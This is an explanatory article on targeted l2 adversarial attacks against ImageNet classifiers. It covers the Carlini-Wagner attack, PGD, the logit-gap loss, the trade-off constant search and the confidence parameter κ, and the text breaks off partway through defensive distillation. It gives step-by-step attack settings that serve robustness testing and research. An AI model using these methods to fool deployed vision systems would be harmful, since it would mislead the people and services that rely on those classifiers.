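# Targeted l2 adversarial attacks on ImageNet classifiers: Carlini-Wagner, projected gradient descent with line search, and attacks confined to a patch

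## What is a targeted l2 attack on an image classifier?

A targeted l2 attack takes an image that a classifier labels correctly, changes its pixel values slightly, and returns a near-copy that the classifier assigns to a class the attacker chose in advance. "l2" refers to ordinary Euclidean distance, which the attack uses to measure the change. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and they call such methods evasion attacks because the attacker changes the input and leaves the trained model alone. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a person looking at the altered image still recognises the original class. In a typical case, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of a race car so that a standard network classified it as a tiger, as described in *secml*, their paper about a software library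 of that name.

### From pixels to a label

That network was ResNet-18, a fairly small classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has 11.7 million parameters, distinguishes 1,000 classes, and ranks the right one first about 70% of the time. Before classification, according to PyTorch's *resnet18* documentation, the software resizes the photograph to 256 pixels, cuts out the central square of 224 by 224, scales every value to between 0 and 1, and then normalises each colour channel with a fixed mean and standard deviation. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image x is at this point a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

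From these numbers the network computes 1,000 raw scores, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z₁₀₀₀ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

The softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit is also the most probable, and the classifier outputs it as the label. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits. A class that leads a rival by 2 logits is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. Once a class leads every other class by 20, its probability differs from 1 by at most about two millionths. Much of the arithmetic of attacks uses logits because any further lead barely changes the probabilities but is still easy to measure in the logits.

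These attacks need white-box access, which means the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. The attacker can then compute the gradient of a chosen output, such as the tiger logit, with respect to the image. This gradient consists of 150,528 partial derivatives, one for each input value, and each gives the rate at which the output changes as that value changes. A single backward pass computes all of them. The attack uses the gradient to adjust the image while the parameters stay fixed, whereas training uses backward passes to adjust the parameters.

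Few real attackers have white-box access to the model they target. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, still call the assumption realistic, because an attacker who can only send inputs to a model can train a substitute, attack that, and transfer the results to the original. White-box access also allows a worst-case evaluation, as Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, and this is probably the better reason for anyone testing a model to assume it.

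### Measuring the change

The perturbation δ is the attacked image minus the original, value by value. Its l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

If an image has just three values, (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), and its attacked version is (0.53, 0.16, 0.90), the perturbation is (0.03, −0.04, 0) and its l2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0) = 0.05. Two other norms common in this field are the l0 norm, which counts how many values changed (here 2), and the l∞ norm, which is the size of the largest change (here 0.04).

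Because the l2 norm squares each change, a few large changes increase it more than many small ones with the same total. A perturbation with a norm of 1 can turn a single value from fully off to fully on, or change each of 150,528 values by about 0.0026. This makes the norm suitable for attacks meant to escape notice, though Carlini and Wagner concede that no such norm measures human perception perfectly.

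The attacked image must also be a valid image, so the box constraint requires 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i. A value of 0.98, for example, can rise by at most 0.02. An attacker can confine the change to one part of the picture by tightening the bounds on the pixels outside it.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Call the class the attacker has chosen the target class, t. The logit gap is the largest logit among all the other classes minus the target's logit:

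gap(x) = max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x) − z_t(x)

A targeted attack succeeds when the gap is negative. Suppose the race-car photograph gets logits of 14 for race car, 11 for sports car and 2 for tiger, with everything else lower. With tiger as the target, the gap is 14 − 2 = 12. If the attacked image gets 8, 7 and 9 for the same classes, the gap is 8 − 9 = −1 and the label is tiger. The definition takes the maximum over every other class because pushing race car below tiger would not be enough if sports car still had the highest logit.

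An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) prefer to call targeted attacks "error-specific" and untargeted ones "error-generic", because "targeted" already meant an attack on particular samples or users in security research. They write the untargeted problem as raising the score of the highest-scoring wrong class above that of the true class. For the targeted problem, they flip the sign of the objective and replace the true class with the target, which amounts to minimising the logit gap.

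An untargeted attack is easier than a targeted one, and on ImageNet it can be trivially easy because so many classes are similar. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio pointed out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) that an untargeted attack may merely swap one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the image, which tends to produce errors such as classifying a dog as an airplane.

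The size of the perturbation depends heavily on the target. Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images on Inception v3, which takes 299 × 299 × 3 inputs. All their l2 attacks succeeded, but the mean norm of the perturbation was 0.32 for untargeted attacks, 0.96 for a random target, and 2.22 for the least likely class. The largest mean is about seven times the smallest, so a perturbation size is hard to interpret without knowing how the target was chosen. Carlini and Wagner also describe attacking every wrong class and reporting either the easiest (the best case) or the hardest (the worst case). This takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes, so for ImageNet they propose sampling 100 of them.

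Success rates may not show how much the choice of target matters. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (Filus and Cruz-Duarte, 2025) used language and vision-language models to choose as targets the class names most and least similar in meaning to the true one. When CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, supplied the similarities, the Carlini-Wagner attack reached the similar target on 26% to 47% of images, depending on the network, and the dissimilar target on 1% to 9%. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which steps along the gradient and moves the image back whenever it leaves the permitted region, reached both kinds of target 99% to 100% of the time.

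Carlini-Wagner's inventors reached even the least likely class every time, so the low success rates more likely reflect the settings of those runs than an inability to reach distant targets. PGD's 100% success rate doesn't show that all targets are equally hard, because differences in difficulty can still appear in the distance needed to reach them.

The word "targeted" can also confuse because people who evaluate defences often run targeted attacks without caring about the target. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the target to guide the search and counts any misclassification found on the way as a success. Even then, a poor choice of target can make the attack fail. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, tries only nine target classes per image, by default the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024)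 presents ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed but an attack towards the class with the 18th or 52nd highest logit succeeded. In the race car example, by contrast, the attack succeeds only if the classifier answers "tiger".

### The smallest change, or the most confident error

There are two ways to turn this goal into an optimisation problem. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that does the job:

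minimise ‖δ‖₂
subject to: the classifier outputs t for x + δ, and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

A fixed-budget attack starts from a perturbation budget ε, the largest norm the attacker allows, and searches inside it for the strongest error:

minimise L(x + δ, t)
subject to: ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

Here L is a loss, a number that falls as the classifier leans further towards the target. The logit gap itself will serve.

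The two problems have different solutions, and a linear approximation shows why. Let w be the gradient of the logit gap at the original image. For small changes, the gap at x + δ is roughly gap(x) + w·δ. Among all perturbations of a given norm, the one pointing directly against w lowers the gap most, by ‖w‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂. So the gap reaches zero at a distance of

gap(x) / ‖w‖₂

from the original. The points where the gap is zero form the decision boundary of the target class. With the gap of 12 from the example above and a gradient of norm 8 (an invented figure), the boundary is 1.5 away.

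A minimum-norm attack stops at a norm just above 1.5, where tiger barely wins, because the constraint is already met and going further would only increase the norm it minimises. A fixed-budget attack with ε = 2 continues past that point, because every further step lowers the loss and the loss doesn't penalise larger norms within the budget. It ends at the edge of the budget, where the gap is 12 − 16 = −4 and tiger is e⁴ ≈ 55 times as probable as the runner-up. With ε = 1, the same attack ends at a gap of +4 and fails.

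The formula also suggests how the class ranked 52nd can be an easier target than the class ranked second. The 52nd class has a larger gap, but its boundary is closer if that gap falls steeply enough as the image changes.

Real networks are not linear, and the box constraint also limits the perturbation, but the linear approximation is less crude than this suggests. Carlini and Wagner followed the target's logit along the straight line from original images to their adversarial versions and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. They tested this on the small images of MNIST and CIFAR, not on ImageNet.

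Researchers have disagreed about which formulation is preferable. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues objected that an example which only just crosses the boundary is "easily thwarted by slightly adjusting the decision threshold", so a sensible attacker would aim for high confidence. Biggio and Roli later called the idea that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed the main misconception in the area. They argued that minimal perturbations are good for studying how sensitive a network is, but that a security assessment should assume an attacker who perturbs the input as much as the limits allow. Demontis and colleagues add that examples misclassified with high confidence are more likely to fool other models.

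These are good arguments about attackers but weaker ones about measurement, where the minimum-norm attack has a practical advantage. A fixed-budget run shows whether the attack succeeds on each image at one value of ε. A minimum-norm run returns a distance for each image, and from those distances one can calculate the share of images on which the attack fails at any chosen ε. Scionis and colleagues call the plot of this share against ε the robustness-perturbation curve, and point out that two models' curves can cross, so the model that looks more robust at one budget looks less robust at another.

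The distances are upper bounds on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, since a better attack may find a smaller one. When a fixed-budget attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist within its budget.

### Where the two formulations came from

Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli date the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter. For a while, researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files. When the classifier was nonlinear, their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious samples, which they attributed to the nonlinearity.

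The explanation was wrong; the attack had been too weak for a nonlinear classifier. Biggio and colleagues, now including Šrndić and Laskov, instead followed the gradient of the classifier's scoring function. Their algorithm takes a step of fixed length downhill and, if the sample is then too far from its starting point, projects it back to the edge of the permitted region. It evaded both support vector machines and neural networks. This is a fixed-budget attack, very close to what people now call PGD.

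Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), without malware in mind. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to know what deep networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change that would alter a classification, expecting it to visibly transform the background or the object itself. The changes were almost imperceptible. The paper shows randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, classified as an ostrich after the attack.

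Their formulation was the minimum-norm problem given above, target class and box constraint included. Because the requirement that the classifier output t is hard to handle directly, Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty and minimised

c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

inside the box. For this they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients, in a version that respects upper and lower bounds. They repeated the optimisation for different values of the constant c, looking for the one that gave the closest successful image. With a convex loss the procedure would find the exact minimum; neural networks are not convex, so it gives an approximation. Carlini and Wagner later kept this problem and the search over c, but moved the constant to the other term and replaced the loss.

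## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack find a small change?

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier output a target class t. Gradient descent cannot use the condition "the classifier outputs t" directly, because the condition is either true or false and stays false until the image reaches the decision boundary, so it provides no direction to move in. The attack replaces the condition with a number that measures how far the image is from meeting it, and minimises the sum of that number and the size of the perturbation.

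### From a condition to a penalty

The replacement is a function f that is at most 0 when the classifier outputs t and positive when it outputs anything else. The logit gap already behaves this way (ties aside), and the attack uses the gap with everything below zero cut off:

f(x′) = max(gap(x′), 0)

A race car with a gap of 12 to tiger has f = 12. Once the gap has fallen to −1, f is 0, and it would still be 0 at a gap of −20. The cut-off removes any reward for pushing the image deeper into the target class than necessary. (The confidence parameter κ moves the cut-off to −κ; everything here assumes κ = 0.)

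The attack then minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

with the box constraint as the only remaining condition. The trade-off constant c is a positive number that sets how much a unit of logit gap weighs against a unit of squared distance. Squaring the norm doesn't change which perturbation is smallest. It does give the distance term a slope of zero at δ = 0, so that even a weak pull from f gets the image moving.

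The linear example from the previous section shows how c affects the distance the image moves. The gap there was 12, its gradient had norm 8, and the boundary was 1.5 away. If the image moves a distance d straight towards the boundary, the sum is d² + c·(12 − 8d) until the gap closes. Its derivative is 2d − 8c, so the minimum is at d = 4c. With c = 0.1, the image moves by 0.4. With c = 0.3, it moves by 1.2, which leaves a gap of 2.4, so the label is still race car. With c = 0.375, it moves by 1.5 and reaches the boundary.

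Any larger c gives 1.5 as well, because past the boundary f is flat and only the distance term still has a slope. So the penalised problem has the same solution as the original one as soon as c reaches a threshold, which in the linear case is

2 · gap(x) / ‖w‖₂²

where w is again the gradient of the gap. Carlini and Wagner state the general version: for some c, the best solution of the penalised problem is also the best solution of the constrained one.

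### Keeping every pixel value valid

Szegedy and colleagues had used an optimiser with built-in bounds. Carlini and Wagner wanted to use optimisers without them, especially Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale each coordinate's step. So they tried three other ways of enforcing the box constraint.

One way to keep pixel values between 0 and 1 is to take an ordinary gradient step and then clip any value outside that range. Carlini and Wagner call this projected gradient descent, though it enforces only the pixel range, whereas the PGD attack also keeps the perturbation within a budget. Clipping can work badly with optimisers that carry part of each step into the next, because it changes the image without changing what they carry over.

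Another option is to let the values run outside the box and clip only the copy on which the attack evaluates f. Values of 1.2 and 1.3 then both count as 1, so the partial derivative of f is zero at either value, and the gradient of f doesn't indicate that lowering the value to 0.9 would help.

The remaining option, and the one in the finished attack, is a change of variables. For each pixel value the attack optimises a new variable wᵢ, unrelated to the gradient w above, and computes the pixel value from it:

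xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ · (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1 and the image stays valid whatever value the optimiser gives wᵢ. For example, a pixel value of 0.98 corresponds to wᵢ ≈ 1.95. Raising wᵢ by 1 brings the pixel to about 0.997, and lowering wᵢ by 1 instead brings it to about 0.87.

The substitution slows changes to very dark and very bright pixels. A pixel with value v changes at a rate of 2v(1 − v) as wᵢ changes, which is 0.5 for mid-grey but only 0.04 at 0.98. Adam partly compensates by enlarging the steps of coordinates whose gradients have been small. At exactly 0 or 1, the rate is zero and wᵢ would be infinite, so implementations first shrink the range of pixel values slightly.

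### Seven functions, three box methods

The logit gap was one of seven candidates for f. Carlini and Wagner tested all 21 combinations of a candidate and one of the three box methods on 1,000 random instances. For each instance, they searched over c in 20 steps, with 10,000 Adam iterations per step. They found the same ranking on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (tiny colour photographs), and published the MNIST numbers. The table shows the average case, in which the target is a random wrong class. Each cell gives the mean distance over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

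| Function f | tanh | Clipping inside f | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Gap between probabilities, cut off at 0 | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Gap between probabilities, smoothed | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below ½ | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
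| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| Logit gap, cut off at 0 | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| Logit gap, smoothed | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the target's probability, and earlier attacks usually used it too. The results in the table don't support Carlini and Wagner's claim that it performs worst. With tanh, cross-entropy needed perturbations about a quarter larger than the logit gap did (4.35 against 3.47), but it always succeeded, while the three functions built directly on probabilities failed on roughly half the instances. The 3.22 in the second row looks like the best result only because it leaves out the 56% of instances on which the attack failed, presumably the hard ones.

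With the logit gap, simple clipping after each step gave slightly smaller perturbations (3.41) than tanh did, despite the worry about momentum. But a 2% difference is a weak reason to give up tanh, which works with any optimiser.

The distances in this comparison don't fit the paper's later results, where the finished attack has an average distance of 1.76 on MNIST with random targets. If the comparison lists squared distances, much of the discrepancy goes away (1.76² ≈ 3.1), and the perturbations found with cross-entropy were only about 12% longer than those found with the logit gap.

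### Why some functions have no good c

Carlini and Wagner explain the differences by whether one value of c can work for a whole run. This requires the gradients of f and the distance term to stay in proportion from the original image to the boundary. The logit gap falls roughly linearly, so its slope stays about the same. But the target's probability is almost flat while its logit is far below the highest one, then rises steeply just before the target becomes the top class.

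In the linear example, let f be the amount by which the target's probability falls short of ½, and suppose that only one other class matters. At a distance of about 0.125 from the original image, the slope of f is so small that the image moves farther only if c is above roughly 1,900. At the boundary, a c of 1.5 would be enough. A run that moves past the starting region therefore reaches the boundary with a constant more than a thousand times too large, and the distance term then has almost no influence on where the image goes.

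The paper's measurements are more extreme. When Carlini and Wagner tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average constant for this function was 10⁶. For cross-entropy, they report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

That second measurement is odd, because the gradient of *targeted* cross-entropy isn't small at the start. The loss's derivative with respect to the target's logit is the target's probability minus 1, which is almost exactly −1 when that probability is near zero, as *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) points out. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) proves that while the classifier is confident in some other class, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is approximately the gradient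 of the logit gap. The cross-entropy gradient goes to zero later, when the classifier has become confident in the target.

An initial gradient of 2⁻²⁰ would fit untargeted cross-entropy, where the attacker lowers the probability of the true class from a starting value near 1. An early draft of the paper used untargeted functions, and the published formula for cross-entropy still has the sign that suits an untargeted attack, so some of the explanation may be left over from that draft. The formula for the logarithm of the target's probability also has a misprint, since it takes the logarithm of a negative number. The obvious correction is −log(2p), where p is the target's probability. This differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so the two functions have the same minimum, yet their rows in the table differ. At least one of the two functions in the experiment was probably not the one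 in the text.

Cross-entropy does have a drawback in this attack, but it is a milder one. In the linear example, its gradient halves between the start and the boundary, so c has to be 0.75, while the logit gap needs only 0.375. Cross-entropy also has no cut-off. With a c ten times too large, the attack still stops at 1.5 when it uses the logit gap, but continues to about 1.84 with cross-entropy, because a more confident error still lowers the sum. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) list the same two difficulties in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. They note that an unbounded loss can dominate the sum and, for untargeted attacks, that the size of the gradient changes during the run.

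Cross-entropy works very well when there is no distance term to balance. Ozbulak and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, scaling the steps so that each one changed the image by the same total amount, whichever loss they used. Cross-entropy reached the target in 55 steps on average, compared with 95 for the logit-gap loss, and had the smallest total l2 perturbation of the four losses they tried. Their setup had no c and no penalty on distance, so this result doesn't contradict the MNIST comparison. It suggests that cross-entropy gives a good direction for changing the image but is hard to balance against a distance penalty.

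When cross-entropy's gradient gets very small after a success, rounding errors can swamp it. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits before the softmax, so that the target's lead takes a value at which these errors are small. The logit gap avoids the problem because it is computed without the softmax.

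### Searching for the trade-off constant

In the linear example, any c above the threshold works equally well. In a real network, a large c can make the search harder. The first steps follow whichever direction lowers f fastest, with little effect from the distance term, so the image may cross the boundary far from the nearest point. It then has to move slowly back along the boundary. Whenever it slips to the wrong side, the f term pushes it out again much more strongly than the distance term pulls it in.

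Carlini and Wagner plotted the attack's results on MNIST for values of the constant c between 0.01 and 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. They use the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance found with the best constant in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

The earlier attack by Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the distance by the constant c instead, so the closest image comes from the *largest* c for which the attack still reaches the target. They write that they looked for the minimum c, which seems to be a slip.

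The search has to start over for each image. Rony and colleagues recorded best constants on MNIST from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a range of about 65,000 to one. Networks trained with adversarial examples often needed higher values. The threshold in the linear case, 2 · gap(x) / ‖w‖₂², suggests why the range is so wide. The gradient's norm is squared in the denominator, so an image where the gradient is ten times smaller needs a constant a hundred times larger. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the main weakness of penalty methods is that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and models and takes many iterations to find.

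### The algorithm in steps

*l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) implements the attack with the settings below. The input is an image x and a target class t, and κ is 0.

1. Convert every pixel value to its tanh variable, after shrinking the range very slightly so that pure black and pure white give finite numbers. Set c to 0.001.
2. Start from the original image, with Adam's running averages at zero.
3. Compute the current image x′ = ½ · (tanh(w) + 1), its logits, and the sum ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(gap(x′), 0).
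4. If the classifier outputs t for x′, and x′ is closer to x than any earlier success, save x′.
5. Compute the gradient of the sum with respect to w and take one Adam step with a learning rate of 0.01.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the run has had 10,000 iterations.
7. If no c has succeeded so far, multiply c by 10. Otherwise set c halfway between the largest constant that failed and the smallest that succeeded.
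8. Go back to step 2, until the attack has tried nine values of c. Return the saved image. If there is none, the attack has failed.

A value of c counts as a success if any of its 10,000 images gets the label t. The last one may not, because with κ = 0 the image tends to hover around the boundary, as f pushes it across and the distance term pulls it back.

In the linear example, where the threshold is 0.375, the nine values would be 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.4375, 0.381 and 0.353. The first three fail and 1 succeeds. The remaining five narrow the interval, and the smallest successful constant, 0.381, is within 2% of the threshold. For an image that needs a constant of 30, the attack would use six of its nine values to reach its first success, at 100, leaving three for refinement. With ten or more search steps, the code uses the last one to try the smallest successful constant again.

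The full attack can take 90,000 forward and backward passes per image, and the search for c accounts for most of that computation. Ozbulak and colleagues found that the logit-gap loss is only about 3% slower to compute than the fastest alternative. Fixing c can save time, as Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, including Carlini, note in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

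Software libraries differ in how they set c. *Torchattacks* (2020) leaves the choice to the user. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) searches for c by bisection and stops if it exceeds a ceiling, but it also replaces Adam with gradient descent that doubles or halves its step size as needed. Results reported as "Carlini-Wagner" in two papers can therefore come from quite different attacks.

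With a fixed c, the attack may fail on an image only because c is too small for it, or produce a large perturbation because c is too big. Rony and colleagues tested a version that ran for 100 iterations with a single constant tuned for the dataset. On ImageNet, it reached the hardest of 100 random targets for 66% of images, while the full attack reached it for all of them. The small number of iterations must have contributed to the failures, along with the fixed constant. Still, settings like these would produce low success rates like those Filus and Cruz-Duarte reported for Carlini-Wagner.

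Even with a good c, gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, where no small change improves the perturbation even though a smaller perturbation exists elsewhere. To address this, Carlini and Wagner describe starting from several random points in a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. *l2_attack.py* omits this and starts every run from the original image.

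### Rounding to 8-bit pixel values

The optimisation treats pixel values as real numbers, but an image file usually stores each one as a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner ignore this while optimising, then round each value to the nearest whole number, which they say degrades the result slightly. If the classifier no longer assigns the target label after rounding, they use a greedy search that changes one value at a time to a neighbouring whole number until the attack works again.

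On ImageNet, rounding can substantially change the perturbation the optimiser found. One pixel level is 1/255 ≈ 0.0039 on the scale from 0 to 1, so rounding cancels any change smaller than about 0.002. Inception v3 takes 268,203 input values. A perturbation with a norm of 0.32, the average for the untargeted attack, would change each value by only 0.0006 if it were spread evenly, and rounding would erase it. Real perturbations are uneven, so their larger changes survive.

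A minimum-norm attack is especially vulnerable to rounding because it stops just across the class boundary. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) compared attacks with and without the requirement that pixel values be whole numbers, and found that Carlini-Wagner and an l2 version of PGD both failed more often with it, since rounding sometimes moved the image back into its true class. Rounding had little effect on large perturbations or on images with few pixels, such as MNIST digits. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) objects that Carlini and Wagner called the effect slight before anyone had studied it comprehensively. *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* concludes from theory and experiments that plain rounding destroys the perturbation's ability to fool the classifier.

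Later methods build the rounding into the attack. Rony and colleagues round at every iteration of their attack, so the optimiser can correct for the effect. *DMS* (2024) rounds at the end but uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, and then deals with any images that still fail. Greedy repair is simpler, and it changes nothing when rounding has done no harm. With any of these methods, a reported distance applies to an actual image file only if it is measured after rounding. Papernot and colleagues warn that some perturbations are too small for 8-bit values to capture.

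### The ImageNet results of 2017

In the 2017 ImageNet test described earlier, the attack always succeeded, with mean distances of 0.32 for untargeted attacks, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the least likely class. Rony and colleagues take "least likely class" to mean the sampled class that needed the largest perturbation, which is not necessarily the class with the lowest probability.

The only earlier l2 attack in that test is DeepFool, which treats the network as linear. It computes the distance to each class's boundary as gap(x)/‖w‖₂, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The comparison includes no targeted version of DeepFool. In the untargeted case, it also succeeded on every image, with a mean distance of 0.91, nearly three times Carlini-Wagner's 0.32.

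This result made Carlini-Wagner the standard of comparison for l2 attacks, but it didn't hold up well when others repeated it. A year later, Rony and colleagues ran Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool on Inception v3, using 1,000 correctly classified images that they selected themselves. Carlini-Wagner, with nine search steps of up to 10,000 iterations each, had an average l2 distance of 0.47, compared with 0.38 for DeepFool. DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images, which makes its average look better than it should, but its median was also lower (0.27 against 0.40), even with every failure counted as a very large distance.

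The two experiments used different images and different implementations of both attacks, and either difference could have caused the reversal. For targeted attacks, Rony and colleagues copied the 0.96 and 2.22 from the 2017 paper instead of running the full search again, and compared them with new results for the attack they were proposing.

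## What does the confidence parameter control?

The loss in the previous section stops falling once the target class draws level with its strongest rival, so the attack returns an image that the classifier only just assigns to the target. An attacker who wants a more decisive error can raise the confidence parameter κ, which Carlini and Wagner leave at 0 by default. The full version of their loss is

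f(x′) = max(gap(x′), −κ)

With κ = 20, f falls until the target leads every other class by at least 20 logits, then stays at −20. Each extra logit of lead up to 20 lowers the sum ‖δ‖₂² + c·f by c, and a wider lead does not lower it further. Carlini's code instead uses max(0, gap(x′) + κ), which is larger by κ everywhere, so it leads to the same image.

### What a lead of κ logits means

A lead of κ logits makes the target class exp(κ) times as probable as the runner-up. That is about 148 times for a lead of 5, 22,000 times for 10, and 485 million times for 20.

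These odds compare the target with the runner-up alone. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, if all the other classes tied with the runner-up, a lead of 5 would give the target a probability of only 148/(148 + 999) ≈ 13%. In practice most classes are far behind, so the probability is much higher. With a lead of 10, it is at least 95% even if all the others tie.

The same κ can be much harder to reach on one network than on another, because the scale of the logits varies between networks. Multiplying the weights and biases of a network's last layer by 10 makes every logit ten times larger without changing any image's label, but κ = 20 then requires only what κ = 2 required before. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large test of attacks on commercial image classifiers, raises this objection and proposes measuring confidence by the difference between the two highest probabilities. That measure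 depends less on scale, but it barely distinguishes a logit lead of 10 from a lead of 20, since the difference in probability is almost exactly 1 for both.

### How κ and c together set the size of the perturbation

The linear approximation used earlier for κ = 0 extends to any κ. Let m be the logit gap at the original image, and let g point in the direction in which the gap falls fastest:

gap(x + δ) = m − g·δ

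If the image moves a distance d along g, the attack minimises

d² + c · max(m − ‖g‖₂·d, −κ)

Until the lead reaches κ, the derivative of this sum is 2d − c‖g‖₂, which is zero at d = c‖g‖₂/2. The lead reaches κ at d = (m + κ)/‖g‖₂, and going farther only adds distance. The image stops at whichever of these points comes first:

‖δ‖₂ = the smaller of c‖g‖₂/2 and (m + κ)/‖g‖₂

So κ determines the size of the perturbation only if c is at least 2(m + κ)/‖g‖₂². With a smaller c, the size depends on c. The table gives examples for m = 10 and ‖g‖₂ = 10.

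| κ | c | Norm of the perturbation | Target's lead | Lead reaches κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −5 | no |
| 0 | 0.2 or more | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 20 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 | no |
| 20 | 0.6 or more | 3 | 20 | yes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 | no |

With c = 0.4, raising κ from 0 to 10 doubles the norm from 1 to 2, and raising κ further changes nothing. At κ = 1,000,000, the setting in the race-car example, c would have to be about 20,000 before κ had any effect. The norm would then be about 100,000, but the distance between two valid 224 × 224 images is at most 388. With κ this large, only c and the box constraint control the size of the perturbation.

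c therefore resembles the budget ε of a fixed-budget attack, but it doesn't fix the norm. If the gradient's norm is 5 instead of 10, the same c = 0.4 gives a perturbation of norm 1 and leaves a gap of 5, so the attack fails. If the gradient's norm is 20, the perturbation has norm 4 and the target leads by 70. In a real network, the slope also changes during the optimization, which stops where the slope of the gap has fallen to 2‖δ‖₂/c.

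If a network's logits are multiplied by ten, both m and ‖g‖₂ grow tenfold, so the distance at κ = 0, m/‖g‖₂, stays the same. A positive κ then adds only a tenth of the distance it added before, and a given c moves the image up to ten times as far.

### When an attempt counts as a success

Carlini's code subtracts κ from the target's logit and checks whether the result is still the largest logit. An image that the classifier labels "tiger" still counts as a failure if tiger's lead is smaller than κ. This check affects the search over c described earlier.

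For κ = 20 in the linear example, the nine values of c are 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.775, 0.6625, 0.606 and 0.578. At c = 0.55, the target leads the runner-up by 17.5 logits, which makes it about 40 million times as probable, but the code rejects the image because the lead is below 20 and tries a larger c. The smallest successful value is 0.606, close to the threshold of 0.6.

If κ is too large to reach, no attempt counts as a success. The search then reaches c = 100,000 on the ninth attempt, and the code returns an array of zeros, which represents a uniformly grey image because the code stores pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5. It discards any images that the classifier assigned to the target along the way. An attacker who wants to use a very large κ has to fix c and judge success by the label alone.

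Less extreme settings can cause the same problem. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for a fixed number of iterations and found that it produced fewer successful images as κ rose from 60 to 200. A low success rate at high κ may therefore mean only that the attack ran out of iterations before it reached the required lead.

### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner used κ to test defensive distillation, a way of training networks that had apparently cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It has four steps:

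1. Train a first network, the teacher, with a softmax that divides all logits by a constant T, called the temperature.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record the probabilities it gives each class.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce these probabilities, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

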